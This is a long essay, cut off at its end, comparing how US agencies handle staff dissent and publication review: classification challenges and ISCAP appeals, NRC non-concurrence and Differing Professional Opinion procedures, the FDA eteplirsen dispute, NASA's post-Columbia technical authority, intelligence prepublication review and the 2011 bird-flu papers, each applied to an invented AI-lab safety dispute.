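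Challenges were no more common in 2017 than in 2010. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private group that seeks the release of government records, reported 722 challenges in fiscal year 2010, of which 16% succeeded. There were 954 in 2016. In 2017, 8% succeeded, half the 2010 rate if both figures count partial reversals in the same way. Such a fall could result from better classification, weaker challenges or less sympathetic reviewers.

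Some agencies had not set up a procedure for challenges, although the order had required one since 2009. In 2017, only 76% of the 46 agencies in ISOO's figures reported having one, the same share as in 2016, so roughly eleven had none. Staff at those agencies could write directly to the agency head and then appeal to ISCAP, but they would only know this if they knew its bylaws well.

Unredacted claimed that most people with security clearances don't know they have a right to challenge classification decisions, though it cited no survey. The claim is consistent with ISOO's 2017 recommendations that agencies train staff in the procedure and give them incentives to use it.

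A lack of incentives is probably a large part of why agency staff bring so few challenges. An analyst who challenges a classification decision can already read the material. If she wins, the benefit goes mostly to people who could not, while she does the paperwork and risks annoying her superiors. A researcher at an AI lab who wants to publish her own finding has much more to gain, so labs might see more challenges than agencies do, at least from authors. Labs would still see few challenges over findings that nobody on the staff particularly wants to publish.

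Ignorance explains less about why people didn't appeal after a refusal. Agencies upheld 638 classifications in 2017 and had to tell those challengers that they could appeal, yet ISCAP, the outside panel, received no staff appeals that year. Some challengers may have accepted the agency's explanation, and others may have filed later or won inside the agency. But many probably decided that going to ISCAP wasn't worth the trouble.

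### Who decides appeals

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) has six permanent members, one each representing the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. They are senior federal officials chosen by the heads of the bodies they represent, and the President picks the chair from among them. The CIA can add a voting member for cases about information that originated there.

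At least five members must be present for a decision, and reversing an agency takes a majority of those present. An abstention therefore helps the agency. If six members attend and the vote is three to one for the challenger, with two abstentions, the challenger loses.

The panel is more independent than an official reviewing their own decision. Most of its members work for departments that did not classify the document, so they have less reason to protect whoever did. But the bylaws' voting rules don't require members to step aside when their own department made the decision under appeal. The CIA's arrangement is worse, because the agency has a vote only in cases about its own information. One vote rarely decides a case, but a court would not let a party to a dispute help judge it.

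Every member of the panel works for the executive branch. This matters little when one agency is being overcautious about a radio manual, but much more when the whole administration would prefer that something stay secret, because the members' superiors then want the same outcome. Under the order, the panel exists to advise and assist the President, who can change its decisions. An agency head who loses can petition the President, but the order gives a losing challenger no such right.

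In 2017 ISOO recommended adding a member of the public with a security clearance to the panel, to make its decisions more credible. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) still listed no panel members from outside government.

### One staff appeal and a long public queue

ISCAP received and decided one staff appeal in fiscal year 2024, from an authorized holder at the NSA. It upheld the NSA's classification but ordered the agency to mark the information in finer portions. Portion marking means labeling each paragraph or smaller part with its own classification level, so readers can tell which parts are classified and may be able to share more of the document. ISOO did not describe the information, so outsiders can't judge whether the panel was right. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has a seat on the panel, and ISOO did not report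 how the members voted.

Even so, the challenger got more than a simple yes or no. The researcher in the invented AI case would too if a panel upheld the restriction on her reworded requests but told the lab to identify exactly which passages it covered.

Most of ISCAP's cases come from the public. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) explains that a requester can appeal after a refusal, after a year without a first decision from the agency, or after six months without a result from an internal appeal. Agencies rarely answer within the year, partly because they lack resources.

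The panel decided 14 of these public appeals in fiscal year 2024 and closed another 44 because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn them. It received 34 new ones, and about 1,200 were waiting. The queue therefore shrank by 14 + 44 − 34 = 24 appeals, and at that rate it would take 50 years to clear:

1,200 ÷ 24 = 50.

Even this depends on the closures. Without them the queue would grow, because the panel decided only 14 appeals that year and received 34 new ones. Two of the cases it decided had docket numbers from 2014 and 2015. One of those two concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the panel released the documents in full.

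In 2017, one person filed 450 of the 577 appeals that ISCAP received. ISOO complained that a handful of "serial appellants" were taking up very limited resources, regardless of the public interest in the records they wanted. The complaint is partly fair, but one requester can file so many appeals only if agencies keep failing to answer. That year, 76% of appeals reached the panel because agencies had missed their own one-year deadline, up from 18% in 2014.

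The wait for the NSA staff appeal was less than ten years. One case is too few to show that staff get faster treatment, but it suggests the backlog need not deter them.

### The reforms of August 2026

On August 17, 2026, ISOO issued new guidance on how ISCAP handles appeals (ISOO 2026). ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that in more than half of the cases on the docket, an agency had missed a deadline. The panel will now identify these cases and vote on whether to send them back to the agency for a decision. If a case is sent back, the agency gets another year if it never gave a first answer, or another 180 days if it didn't answer an internal appeal.

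The panel has good reason to return these cases, since it decides about 14 appeals a year and is doing work that the agencies should have done. But a requester who has already waited a year for the agency's answer, and perhaps several more for the panel's, may now have to wait another year for the same agency. The returned cases stay on the panel's docket and its staff will track them, but the guidance sets no penalty for missing the second deadline. If agencies are slow because they have too few reviewers, a new deadline won't fix that shortage.

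Thomas's plan to group cases looks more promising. The panel will look for appeals that raise the same question, so that one ruling about a category of information can settle several. Someone who files 450 appeals in a year has probably asked about many related records.

The guidance also gives the panel's decisions more force in later cases. They were already binding across the government, and agencies must now update their classification guides to reflect them. Staff follow these guides when they classify derivatively, so one correction can change many future decisions. Agencies must also consider the panel's precedents when they decide challenges from their own staff, so if ISCAP has already released similar information about radio software, the analyst can cite that ruling.

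Whether agencies follow the precedents will depend on enforcement. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) says it will require agencies to confirm that they have adopted the precedents, and that its inspectors will check agencies' classification guides. In fiscal year 2024, those inspectors carried out five on-site inspections and examined nine guides, finding eight deficient in some way. More than 2,000 guides were in use in 2017, so at nine a year, an agency could ignore a precedent for a long time before inspectors noticed.

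The new deadlines for returned cases apply only to public requests. ISCAP can also return a staff challenge to an agency, but the guidance sets no deadline for the agency's answer.

### What reversal rates can show

ISCAP released more information from 93% of the documents it decided on in fiscal year 2017, whereas agencies overturned classifications in only 8% of their own staff's challenges. These figures measure different things, so they can't show whether staff get a much worse hearing than the public.

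The public mostly asks for old documents. A paper about Laos may have needed protection in 1961 but not in 2024, so its release doesn't show that the original classifier made a mistake. Staff are more likely to challenge documents they use at work, which tend to be newer. Public requesters also include experienced researchers, who can choose records they expect the government to release.

The figures also come from different bodies, since the 8% is how often agencies changed their own classifications and the 93% is from ISCAP, an outside panel. ISCAP may be more willing to release information, but testing this would require giving both bodies the same cases. In many public cases, the agency never answered, so ISCAP had no earlier refusal to reverse.

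The 93% figure also overstates how much challengers win. Of the 338 documents it decided on, ISCAP released 197 in full and 119 in part, and upheld the classification of the other 22. A document counts toward the 93% even if ISCAP released only one harmless sentence from it. The NSA staff member's appeal, however, counts as a loss, although the panel ordered the agency to change its markings.

Neither rate shows how often the government classifies information wrongly, because people choose what to challenge. Suppose that a share *e* of all classification decisions are wrong. Let *a* be the chance that someone challenges a wrong decision and *b* the chance that someone challenges a correct one. If the reviewers never make mistakes, the share of challenges that succeed is

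*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

A high success rate for challenges could mean that an agency is careless, or that it is careful and its staff are good at spotting errors. Suppose that reviewers always rule correctly and 10% of classification decisions are wrong. If staff challenge wrong and correct decisions equally often, 10% of challenges will succeed. If they are 20 times as likely to challenge a wrong decision as a correct one, 69% of challenges will succeed. The success rate would also be 69% if only 1% of decisions were wrong and staff were 220 times as likely to challenge those. Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes the rate even harder to interpret.

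The same problem would arise at an AI lab. If a lab upheld 92% of challenged restrictions, that could be because its judgment was good or because its review panel was biased, and the rate alone would not show which. To find out how often it restricts findings wrongly, the lab would need independent reviewers to check a random sample of restrictions, including ones that nobody had challenged.

In 2017, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) examined 1,006 classified documents from ten agencies and recorded over-classification in 40 of them, or about 4%. The sample was not random, since most of the agencies had known or suspected weaknesses in marking, and the inspectors checked markings as well as the judgment behind them. If 4% of that year's 49 million derivative decisions were too strict, that would be nearly two million errors, and even a tenth of that rate would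 mean almost 200,000. Staff challenges led to 58 reversals. One reversal can correct every document that copied the mistake, but each would have had to correct more than 3,000 decisions on average to cover even the lower estimate.

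## Expert panels for staff who dispute a safety decision

A classification challenge concerns whether a document should stay secret. Some safety agencies also have a professional dissent procedure, which lets expert staff formally dispute a technical or safety decision and have it reviewed. In the invented case, the researcher could use one, without first getting permission to publish, to argue that her lab should not have relied on the 2% figure when it released the model. The reviewers would have to address the 30% figure, and it would be in the company's records even if her paper were never published.

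The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has two procedures for staff who disagree. Staff use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) against it.

### Refusing to sign off on a draft

Most NRC documents go to several people for approval before a manager signs them. Under the NRC's (2020) rules, an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft can refuse to approve it and give reasons on a form. The employee's supervisor can add comments. A senior manager, normally the one above the person due to sign the document, oversees the response. The process doesn't include a panel, and contractors can't use it.

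Usefully, the form stays attached to the draft, so everyone else who must approve the document sees the objection and management's answer to it. Colleagues who have already approved can change their minds. The document normally has to wait until this process is finished, and managers are not allowed to hold the objector responsible for the delay. An AI lab could easily copy this. Executives would find it harder to approve a safety report without much thought if a colleague's written objection were attached to the front.

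### How a Differing Professional Opinion proceeds

Suppose an NRC engineer thinks the agency was wrong to accept a power plant's analysis of flood risk. Under the directive the agency approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023), she should first try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, she submits a form that identifies the position she disputes, explains her own view and describes what could happen if the agency ignores it. She can do this during working hours. The program doesn't accept anonymous submissions, but a manager can file on her behalf and keep her name from everyone else involved.

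The official who runs the program has 10 business days to screen the submission and may spend another 10 trying to broker a settlement. If there is no settlement, a panel, normally of three members, is appointed in the next 10 days. The engineer can propose members, and one should come from her list. The chair is a senior official, normally from outside the office handling the case. Panel members should not have authority over the engineer, and as far as possible should not have helped form the position she disputes.

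The panel and the employee who disputes the decision first agree on a written summary of the issues, so that the panel can't answer a different question. The panel must disregard her qualifications and possible motives. A similar rule would help the AI researcher, whose managers could otherwise discount her objection because she wants a publication.

The panel has 75 business days to report, and the deciding official then has 30. The whole process should therefore take

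10 + 10 + 10 + 75 + 30 = 135 business days,

or about 27 weeks. These are goals, and the agency can extend them.

The panel only advises. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and must explain it in writing but can reject all of the panel's recommendations. In the engineer's case, this is probably the person whose staff accepted the flood analysis.

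If she loses, she has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners themselves if the office reports directly to them. Contractors can't appeal. The agency aims to complete the appeal within 77 business days, and a second panel isn't required. Even if the agency meets every goal, a full case, including the time allowed for filing the appeal, could take 227 business days, or more than 45 weeks.

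The records are not public while the case is open. When it closes, she can ask the agency to consider publishing the file, with her name removed if she prefers. But the official who decided her case also has the final say on which parts to release. Even an unpublished file is hard to hide, because the NRC must keep it for 30 years and list it on an internal website. If a related document goes to the commissioners, the file must go with it.

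The NRC began to replace parts of this procedure in 2025 and 2026, mainly to make it faster.

### Disputes at the nuclear regulator

NRC panels have agreed with complaints that the agency was too strict as well as complaints that it was too lax. After an inspection of the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska in 2017, the agency recorded five violations, and one of its employees filed a DPO arguing that they were not violations. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, a three-person panel agreed that the NRC had lacked justification. Another panel had supported a complaint that the agency improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station in Washington State.

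It is less clear how independent these panels are of the people they review. In 2008 a member of staff disputed how the NRC was closing Generic Safety Issue 191, a long-running question about whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling after a pipe broke. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds (2008), the head of the reactor office, appointed the three people who would examine the complaint. When the case went to appeal in July 2009, Leeds also wrote the statement of views on it. The NRC (2010) included both memos in the case file it published in June 2010, 19 months after the panel was appointed, so outsiders can at least see that one official had both roles.

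Michael Peck used both of the NRC's procedures. He had been the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. He believed that an earthquake on newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its license allowed for. He refused to concur in 2012, without success, and filed a DPO in July 2013. The panel and the head of the reactor office both disagreed with him. In September 2014 the executive director rejected his appeal, and the plant kept running.

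The NRC then published the file, but the Associated Press had already obtained the document and reported Peck's argument in August. For a year the public had no official way to learn that an inspector thought the plant was operating outside its license. Peck may well have been wrong about the earthquake risk, but the published file lets other seismologists and engineers check his reasoning and the panel's.

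### Whether filers suffered for it

The directive forbids retaliation against filers and bars managers from marking them down in performance reviews. There is little evidence on how well this works. One staff survey found that 69% of the NRC's workforce would be willing to use the two procedures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*. The group compared this with the 70% of workers who had felt free to raise concerns with management at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that the NRC kept shut until 2004, partly because of its poor safety culture.

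The comparison is embarrassing for the NRC but a bit unfair, because the two questions measure different things. Someone can feel free to talk to a manager and still not want to file a formal dissent. Neither survey result shows what happened to people who did file.

The NRC's own review provides little evidence about retaliation. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from interviews, surveys and written comments. Some were about trust, reviewers' independence and the experience of filing. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not confirm or refute the others, and the agency kept no comparable record of how filers fared afterwards. Harrison warned, however, that staff may stay silent if they expect bad consequences or don't trust the process to reach a sound decision.

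*Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, by the NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, recommended that managers define what they expected of the process and tell staff clearly. An employee who doesn't know whether her manager sees objecting as part of her job or as an insult will probably keep her objection to herself.

### The dispute over eteplirsen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published far more about its best-known internal dispute. In 2016 it had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients lack dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. The main study had only 12 patients, and those tested after about three and a half years of treatment had on average roughly 0.9% of the normal dystrophin level.

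The FDA can grant accelerated approval if a laboratory measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. The dispute was about whether so little dystrophin could plausibly help. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, thought it could and decided to approve the drug, but the scientists who had reviewed it disagreed. In July, Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed against his boss's decision.

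The appeal went to a scientific dispute board chaired by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist. Its main job was to examine whether the drug center had handled the disagreement properly. The board raised concerns about how early Woodcock had formed her view and how closely she had been involved in the review. Borio also agreed with Unger on the science.

None of this was binding. In September the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgment and her authority to decide, and the FDA approved eteplirsen three days later.

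Unger lost, but the FDA published the appeal, the board's report and Califf's decision with the approval documents. Doctors deciding whether to prescribe the drug could therefore read the case against it, written by the official who had overseen its review. In his decision, Califf also wrote that a 2013 journal article reporting much larger gains in dystrophin was misleading, and that its authors should probably retract it. Without the appeal, outsiders would have learned much less about the quality of the evidence.

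The case is a poor guide to how an ordinary FDA reviewer would fare. Unger was a senior official with a review team behind him, and patients' families and investors were watching closely. Harrison's comparison of several organizations lists two practices that could help less prominent staff. The FDA has an ombudsman, a neutral official who is the main contact for dissenting staff, and a decision-maker who rejects a recommendation must write a memo explaining why.

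### NASA after the Columbia accident

A 27-week review is too slow for an engineer worried about a spacecraft already in orbit. In January 2003, insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. On February 1, the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

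In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put much of the blame on NASA's organization. Managers had expected the engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous, when they should have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe. The engineers couldn't prove anything without the photographs. The program managers were responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety requirements, and they were under pressure to keep launches on time. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

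NASA now separates technical authority from the authority to run a program. An engineer who can't accept a decision can register a formal dissent. The engineer and the manager jointly set out the facts and both positions, then take them to the next level of management in both chains of command. If the engineer is still dissatisfied, the dispute can go as high as the head of NASA. There is usually no panel, which makes the process quick enough to use during a flight.

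The AI researcher is in a similar position to the Columbia engineers if her managers demand proof that the 2% figure is misleading but won't let her run more tests. A panel that reviewed only her existing evidence might also reject her complaint for lack of proof. A technical authority that could order the tests would serve her better.

### Who chooses the reviewers and who decides

| | Who reviews the dispute | Who decides | What outsiders can read |
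|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2023 rules | A panel, normally of three, with one member from the filer's list | Normally the head of the office that took the disputed position | The case file, if management agrees to release it |
| FDA, eteplirsen case | A board chaired by the acting chief scientist | The commissioner | The appeal, the board's report and the decision |
| NASA | Managers at the next level up, in both chains of command | The same managers, or someone above them | Usually nothing, since the record stays in the project's files |

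Managers make the final decision at all three agencies, whereas ISCAP, the classification appeals panel, can overrule an agency. One argument for leaving technical decisions with managers is that they have to answer for the consequences if a reactor floods or a drug fails. But the head of an office is a poor choice to judge a complaint about that office, and the NRC could have avoided this by sending the panel's report to a different manager.

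Of the three, the NRC gives the filer the most influence over who reviews the case. The FDA published the most in the eteplirsen dispute, which probably helped outsiders more than a seat on the panel would have. They could read Borio's findings and judge for themselves whether Califf had good reason to set them aside.

### Managers' objections

Managers at the NRC complain mostly about delay, and the agency's data show that non-concurrences have taken an average of 59 business days, or about 12 weeks. Mike King, the executive director for operations, admitted that the agency had been slow and said many of the issues were not very significant for safety (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended in a workshop report that the NRC scale its response to an issue's importance for safety.

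The total burden is small, though. By King's account, staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. A non-concurrence can hold up a license that a company is waiting for, but a DPO concerns a decision the agency has already made. The filer must keep carrying out that decision during the review, so she may lose more from a delay than her managers do. The agency also caused some of the delay itself, because reviewers had to fit this work around their normal jobs.

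The complaint about repeat filers has less support. The NRC received 63 DPOs between 2008 and 2025, fewer than four a year, and the directive already lets it refuse an issue that the same person has raised before, unless there is significant new information. ISCAP's most prolific appellant was a member of the public, whereas NRC engineers have to argue their case to colleagues they will keep working with, which probably discourages frivolous filing.

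Managers also object to reopening settled questions. In its 2025 report to Congress, the NRC said that staff had appealed 25 of the 63 DPO decisions and that only one appeal had changed the outcome. It concluded that appeals were not worth the resources and said its new process would eliminate them.

Only one of the 25 appeals succeeded, but that is weak evidence that the first decisions were right. Each appeal went to someone higher in the same organization, who could rely on the original panel for help and didn't have to appoint a new one. The prospect of an appeal may also have made the first decision-makers more careful, which the reversal rate would not show. If the one successful appeal prevented a serious mistake at a reactor, that could easily have justified the effort spent on the other 24.

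The agency had also changed its view of what the procedures were for. According to slides from the NRC (2002), a review panel had recommended adding the appeal. The people Harrison interviewed broadly agreed that the procedures would be worth keeping even if they never changed a decision, because staff could state their views formally and get an answer. By that standard, a low reversal rate is no reason to abolish appeals. But the interviewees also agreed that the effort spent on a case should match its importance.

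### The faster procedure of 2026

Congress pushed for the change through the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to ensure that dissent affected decisions and schedules only in proportion to the safety issue at stake. A 2025 executive order called for wider reform of the agency. The NRC's March 2026 procedure sets targets of 11 to 15 business days for completing non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for DPOs. A full panel review seems unlikely to fit that schedule, since the 2023 rules allowed 10 days to appoint a panel and 75 for its report.

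King said the reviews would be just as thorough. The agency had tried the new procedure on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days. This shows that the procedure can be quick, but neither case was a DPO, and the speed doesn't show whether the answers were right. Having assigned staff work on nothing else until a case is done does look like a clear improvement.

The new way of sorting cases is more worrying. The NRC rates each issue as low, medium or high in significance. It closes the low ones without further action, reviews the medium ones and transfers the high ones to other processes. Many dissenters file because they think their managers have underrated a danger. If the NRC makes the same mistake and rates the issue as low, it will close the case without examining that mistake, and the engineer will have no appeal within the program.

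The AI researcher would face the same risk if her lab adopted the NRC's new procedure. Her managers think the rewording problem matters little for the model's safety score, and she thinks it makes the score meaningless. Whoever rated her complaint would settle most of that dispute before any expert looked at her data.

The NRC also checks whether it has already dealt with an issue, to avoid repeating work. But this means a badly argued complaint from years ago could count against a much better one today. A lab that wanted such a filter could copy the exception for significant new information in the 2023 rules.

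Outsiders may learn little about a dissent or how it was answered. In February 2026, NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to reactor oversight, including new criteria for screening inspection findings. An employee had refused to concur on the part about screening. The commissioners received the objection and the response to it in an enclosure that the agency did not make public. They approved the revised criteria on March 25. They may have had good reasons for overruling the objection, but outsiders cannot assess those reasons.

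In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur gave the NRC 15 days to provide every non-concurrence and DPO about its changes under the 2025 executive order, along with management's responses. They could request these objections by type because staff had a formal procedure for filing them, which creates a record that a spoken complaint to a manager would not.

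## Review before publication: intelligence staff and dangerous biology

An NRC engineer can file an objection without anyone's permission, and the objection goes on record. US intelligence staff who want to publish, by contrast, must submit the text to their agency and wait for approval, a duty called prepublication review. If the agency never answers, the text stays unpublished, so the agency can stop a book without finding anything wrong with it.

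Biologists faced similar controls in 2011 and 2012, when American and Dutch officials intervened before two papers on bird flu were published. Those officials had to judge the science as well as the need for secrecy, as an AI lab's reviewers would.

### A duty that lasts for life

The current rules for intelligence staff are in Intelligence Community Directive 711, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in July 2024. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025) reprints the directive with a memo on how to interpret it. The directive covers anyone who has ever had access to classified intelligence through one of the agencies, including contractors and congressional staff. Before publishing anything that might reasonably seem to contain or draw on that intelligence, they must submit it for review. This applies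 to articles, novels, résumés and social media posts alike.

They must do so before showing the text to anyone without the right clearance. The directive's examples include editors, co-authors and lawyers, so an author who wants legal advice about her manuscript may have to submit it first.

*A Step in the Right Direction for Prepublication Review*, by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway in Just Security, reports that more than five million people held security clearances in 2014. It calls prepublication review the largest system of prior restraint (restricting speech before anyone has heard it) in US history.

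The agencies have a decent argument for seeing drafts first. A former officer knows only part of what her agency knows, and a detail that looks harmless to her may help someone else identify a source. She can do damage even by repeating a newspaper story, because readers will take it as confirmation. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court majority relied on testimony from CIA director Admiral Turner that some sources had stopped working with the agency after unreviewed books came out, and that foreign intelligence services had complained.

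Justice Stevens, who dissented, was not convinced. He thought the foreign services might be worried about leaks of classified material, but the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that Frank Snepp's book contained none. Turner's testimony shows that the agency's partners were nervous, but not how much of this was due to books that a reviewer would have approved.

### What the courts decided

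Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and later planned a book about the agency. The government went to court to make him submit his writing to the CIA for review before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that his secrecy agreement was enforceable. However, the CIA could refuse approval only for classified information that was not already public, and it had to respond within 30 days.

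Marchetti could ask a court to review a refusal, but he would have to bring the case himself. The court would check only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public. It would not consider whether the information deserved to be classified, because the majority thought courts were "illequipped" to judge intelligence matters. Judge Craven agreed with the result but would have let courts overturn a classification if the author could prove that it was arbitrary.

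The majority's rule protects an author whose agency tries to cut unclassified criticism, but it does little for one whose agency has classified a harmless fact as Secret. An authorized holder of the information could challenge that classification under section 1.8 of Executive Order 13526. The Obama Presidential Library's *Records mentioning Executive Order 13526 § 1.7 or § 1.8* lists files of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which include appeals connected with prepublication reviews.

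Negotiation helped Marchetti more than the judges did. The government first demanded 339 deletions from his book and later reduced them to 168, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. Reviewers who drop half their cuts probably marked too much at first, though an agency might also end a dispute by conceding a passage it still considers risky.

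Snepp never submitted his book about CIA activities in South Vietnam for review, though he had let officials believe he would. He had already received about $60,000 in advances when the government sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had to hand over all his profits. The majority held that he had broken his agreement by not submitting the book, regardless of its contents. Someone who skips review can therefore lose everything she earned from a text, even if reviewers would have approved it unchanged.

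A footnote in the decision favors authors more than *Marchetti*, which had put the burden of going to court on them. The majority wrote that if Snepp had submitted the manuscript and failed to reach agreement with the CIA, the agency "would have borne the burden of seeking an injunction against publication". An author would still be unwise to rely on the footnote. A former CIA officer who wrote as Ishmael Jones submitted a critical book, was refused permission, and published it anyway in 2008. A federal judge held him liable for breaking his secrecy agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Wins Ruling in Prepublication Review Dispute*.

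Five former officials later challenged the whole system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), arguing that the agencies' rules were vague, covered too much and set no firm deadlines. The Fourth Circuit rejected the challenge. It compared the process to a funnel, in which authors have to submit a great deal so that reviewers can catch accidental disclosures, but reviewers may remove only a little. It also noted that the agencies had set themselves target review times, such as 25 days at the NSA and 30 at the CIA, and held that a few slow reviews of books did not make the rules unconstitutional.

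The court did not decide whether those reviews had taken too long. An author could still sue over a delay in the review of her own book, but a lawsuit would probably delay publication further.

### Delays and inconsistent answers

The courts dismissed the case before anyone tested the plaintiffs' accounts of their own experiences, so these remain allegations. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst who had published nine books, said that reviews usually took less than two months, but that his latest had taken eleven months. He believed the CIA made all its changes to spare itself embarrassment.

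Richard Immerman submitted a history of the CIA for review before publication in January 2013. Reviewers returned it in July with cuts, including some information that government agencies had already published. He appealed within the agency. The published book included roughly 80% of the text that reviewers had first removed.

Timothy Edgar, another plaintiff, also thought some of the cuts to his book were unjustified, but he accepted them. He didn't want to delay publication or spoil his relationship with the reviewers, whom he expected to need again. Other authors presumably accept cuts for the same reasons, so a count of appeals would leave out much of the disagreement.

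A career reviewer spent hundreds of hours on the manuscript of John Bolton's White House memoir and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. According to Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, officials at the National Security Council and the White House then told her not to issue a decision. A political appointee with no experience of such work began a second review, apparently to delay a book critical of the president. The officials could hold up approval without proving that anything in the book was secret.

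In a more recent dispute, a former undercover CIA officer who writes as Sam R. Oyken spent over a decade seeking approval to publish a satirical novel, *The Pickle Factory*. In 2014 the agency refused to let him publish any of it. Its executive director lifted the total ban in 2017, but by Oyken's account the agency then tried to delete more than half the book, and he fought the cuts sentence by sentence. He received final approval in early 2026, according to Enikos' *Αποκαλύψεις από πρώην στέλεχος της CIA*, a Greek article that relays a Washington Post report. The CIA declined to comment. Former officers told the Post that the book disguises genuine details only lightly, so it may have contained secrets in 2014 that were no longer sensitive by 2026, but that would hardly explain a ban on the whole book.

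Nobody knows how typical these cases are. People whose reviews go smoothly have no reason to sue or call a reporter, and Just Security's article on the 2024 directive found that agencies lacked proper systems for tracking submissions. But delays were common enough that the CIA's review board produced a document in 2015 called "Why Is My Review Taking So Long?", which CERL (2021), a center for ethics and law, cites in a court brief.

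The agencies' rules also differed. Before the directive, ODNI wanted to see anything that discussed national security, while under a standard secrecy form people had to check only if they were unsure whether something was classified. At least half of the agencies' policies had no appeal procedure.

### The rules since 2024

Directive 711 requires every intelligence agency to offer an appeal, decided by someone other than the official who refused approval. Agencies may share a draft only with people who need it for the review, and reviews must be free of political bias. An agency may not punish an author for publishing a text it approved. Previously, a current employee could lose her job over a secret that the agency's reviewers had missed. The Justice Department can still prosecute, though according to the directive it would probably take the approval into account.

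The time limits are weaker. Agencies should "strive" to finish within 30 business days, or 90 for a book, and to decide appeals within another 30. An author who appeals a refusal on the day she gets it should therefore have a final answer on her book after

90 + 30 = 120 business days,

or about 24 weeks. If the agency takes longer, it must send her an update every four weeks, but it faces no penalty. Even the target for shorter texts is about six weeks, longer than the 30 days that the court in *Marchetti* set as a maximum.

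Agencies must record their reasons for a refusal, but they don't have to give them to the author. The agency's response marks which passages she may publish. To appeal, she must supply sources or other material to support her claim that the refused passages aren't classified, and she may have to do so without knowing what worried the reviewer. A staff member who files a section 1.8 challenge only has to ask why something is classified.

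The original directive also required authors to submit a text if a "fully-informed person" might think it drew on classified intelligence, which an author who is not fully informed can hardly know. ODNI's January 2025 memo relaxed this test. An author who thinks her text is unclassified now needs to submit it only if she believes an informed intelligence professional might reasonably disagree. Goldsmith and Hathaway call this a major improvement, though still vague enough to discourage some people from writing.

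The directive was still on ODNI's list in July 2026. *PrePublication Review*, a Defense Intelligence Agency web page, estimates that review takes up to 15 business days for an op-ed and about 30 to 90 for a manuscript. A former analyst who wants to comment on this week's news can therefore expect to wait about three weeks. The agency reviews official products first.

The directive also requires agencies to log each submission and report the figures to ODNI every year, with an audit at least once every five years. This may be its most useful provision, because until someone publishes those figures, the argument about delay will rest largely on complaints from authors.

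### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Until then, scientists hadn't known whether the virus could adapt to spread this way among mammals.

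Kawaoka's team combined one protein, hemagglutinin, from an H5N1 virus with genes from an H1N1 virus. The hybrid spread between ferrets in respiratory droplets but killed none of them, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Fouchier's paper was more alarming, because some experts thought his modified viruses were about as dangerous as the original H5N1, which is often fatal in people.

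The authors had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed them. This board advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. It thought the main finding was important for public health, but feared that the details would let someone recreate a virus that spread between mammals. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the papers without those details. Only selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?*

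This is much like publishing the AI researcher's two percentages without her reworded requests, but the bird flu compromise was harder to carry out. An attacker would want to know the mutations, but health officials might also look for them in samples from birds. The full versions therefore had to reach the right laboratories around the world and no one else, and no workable system existed for that.

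### Why the board changed its mind

In February 2012 the authors explained their results and presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The NSABB met again in closed session on March 29 and 30, questioned the authors, and heard from flu researchers, health officials, journal editors and security experts. It also received a classified briefing.

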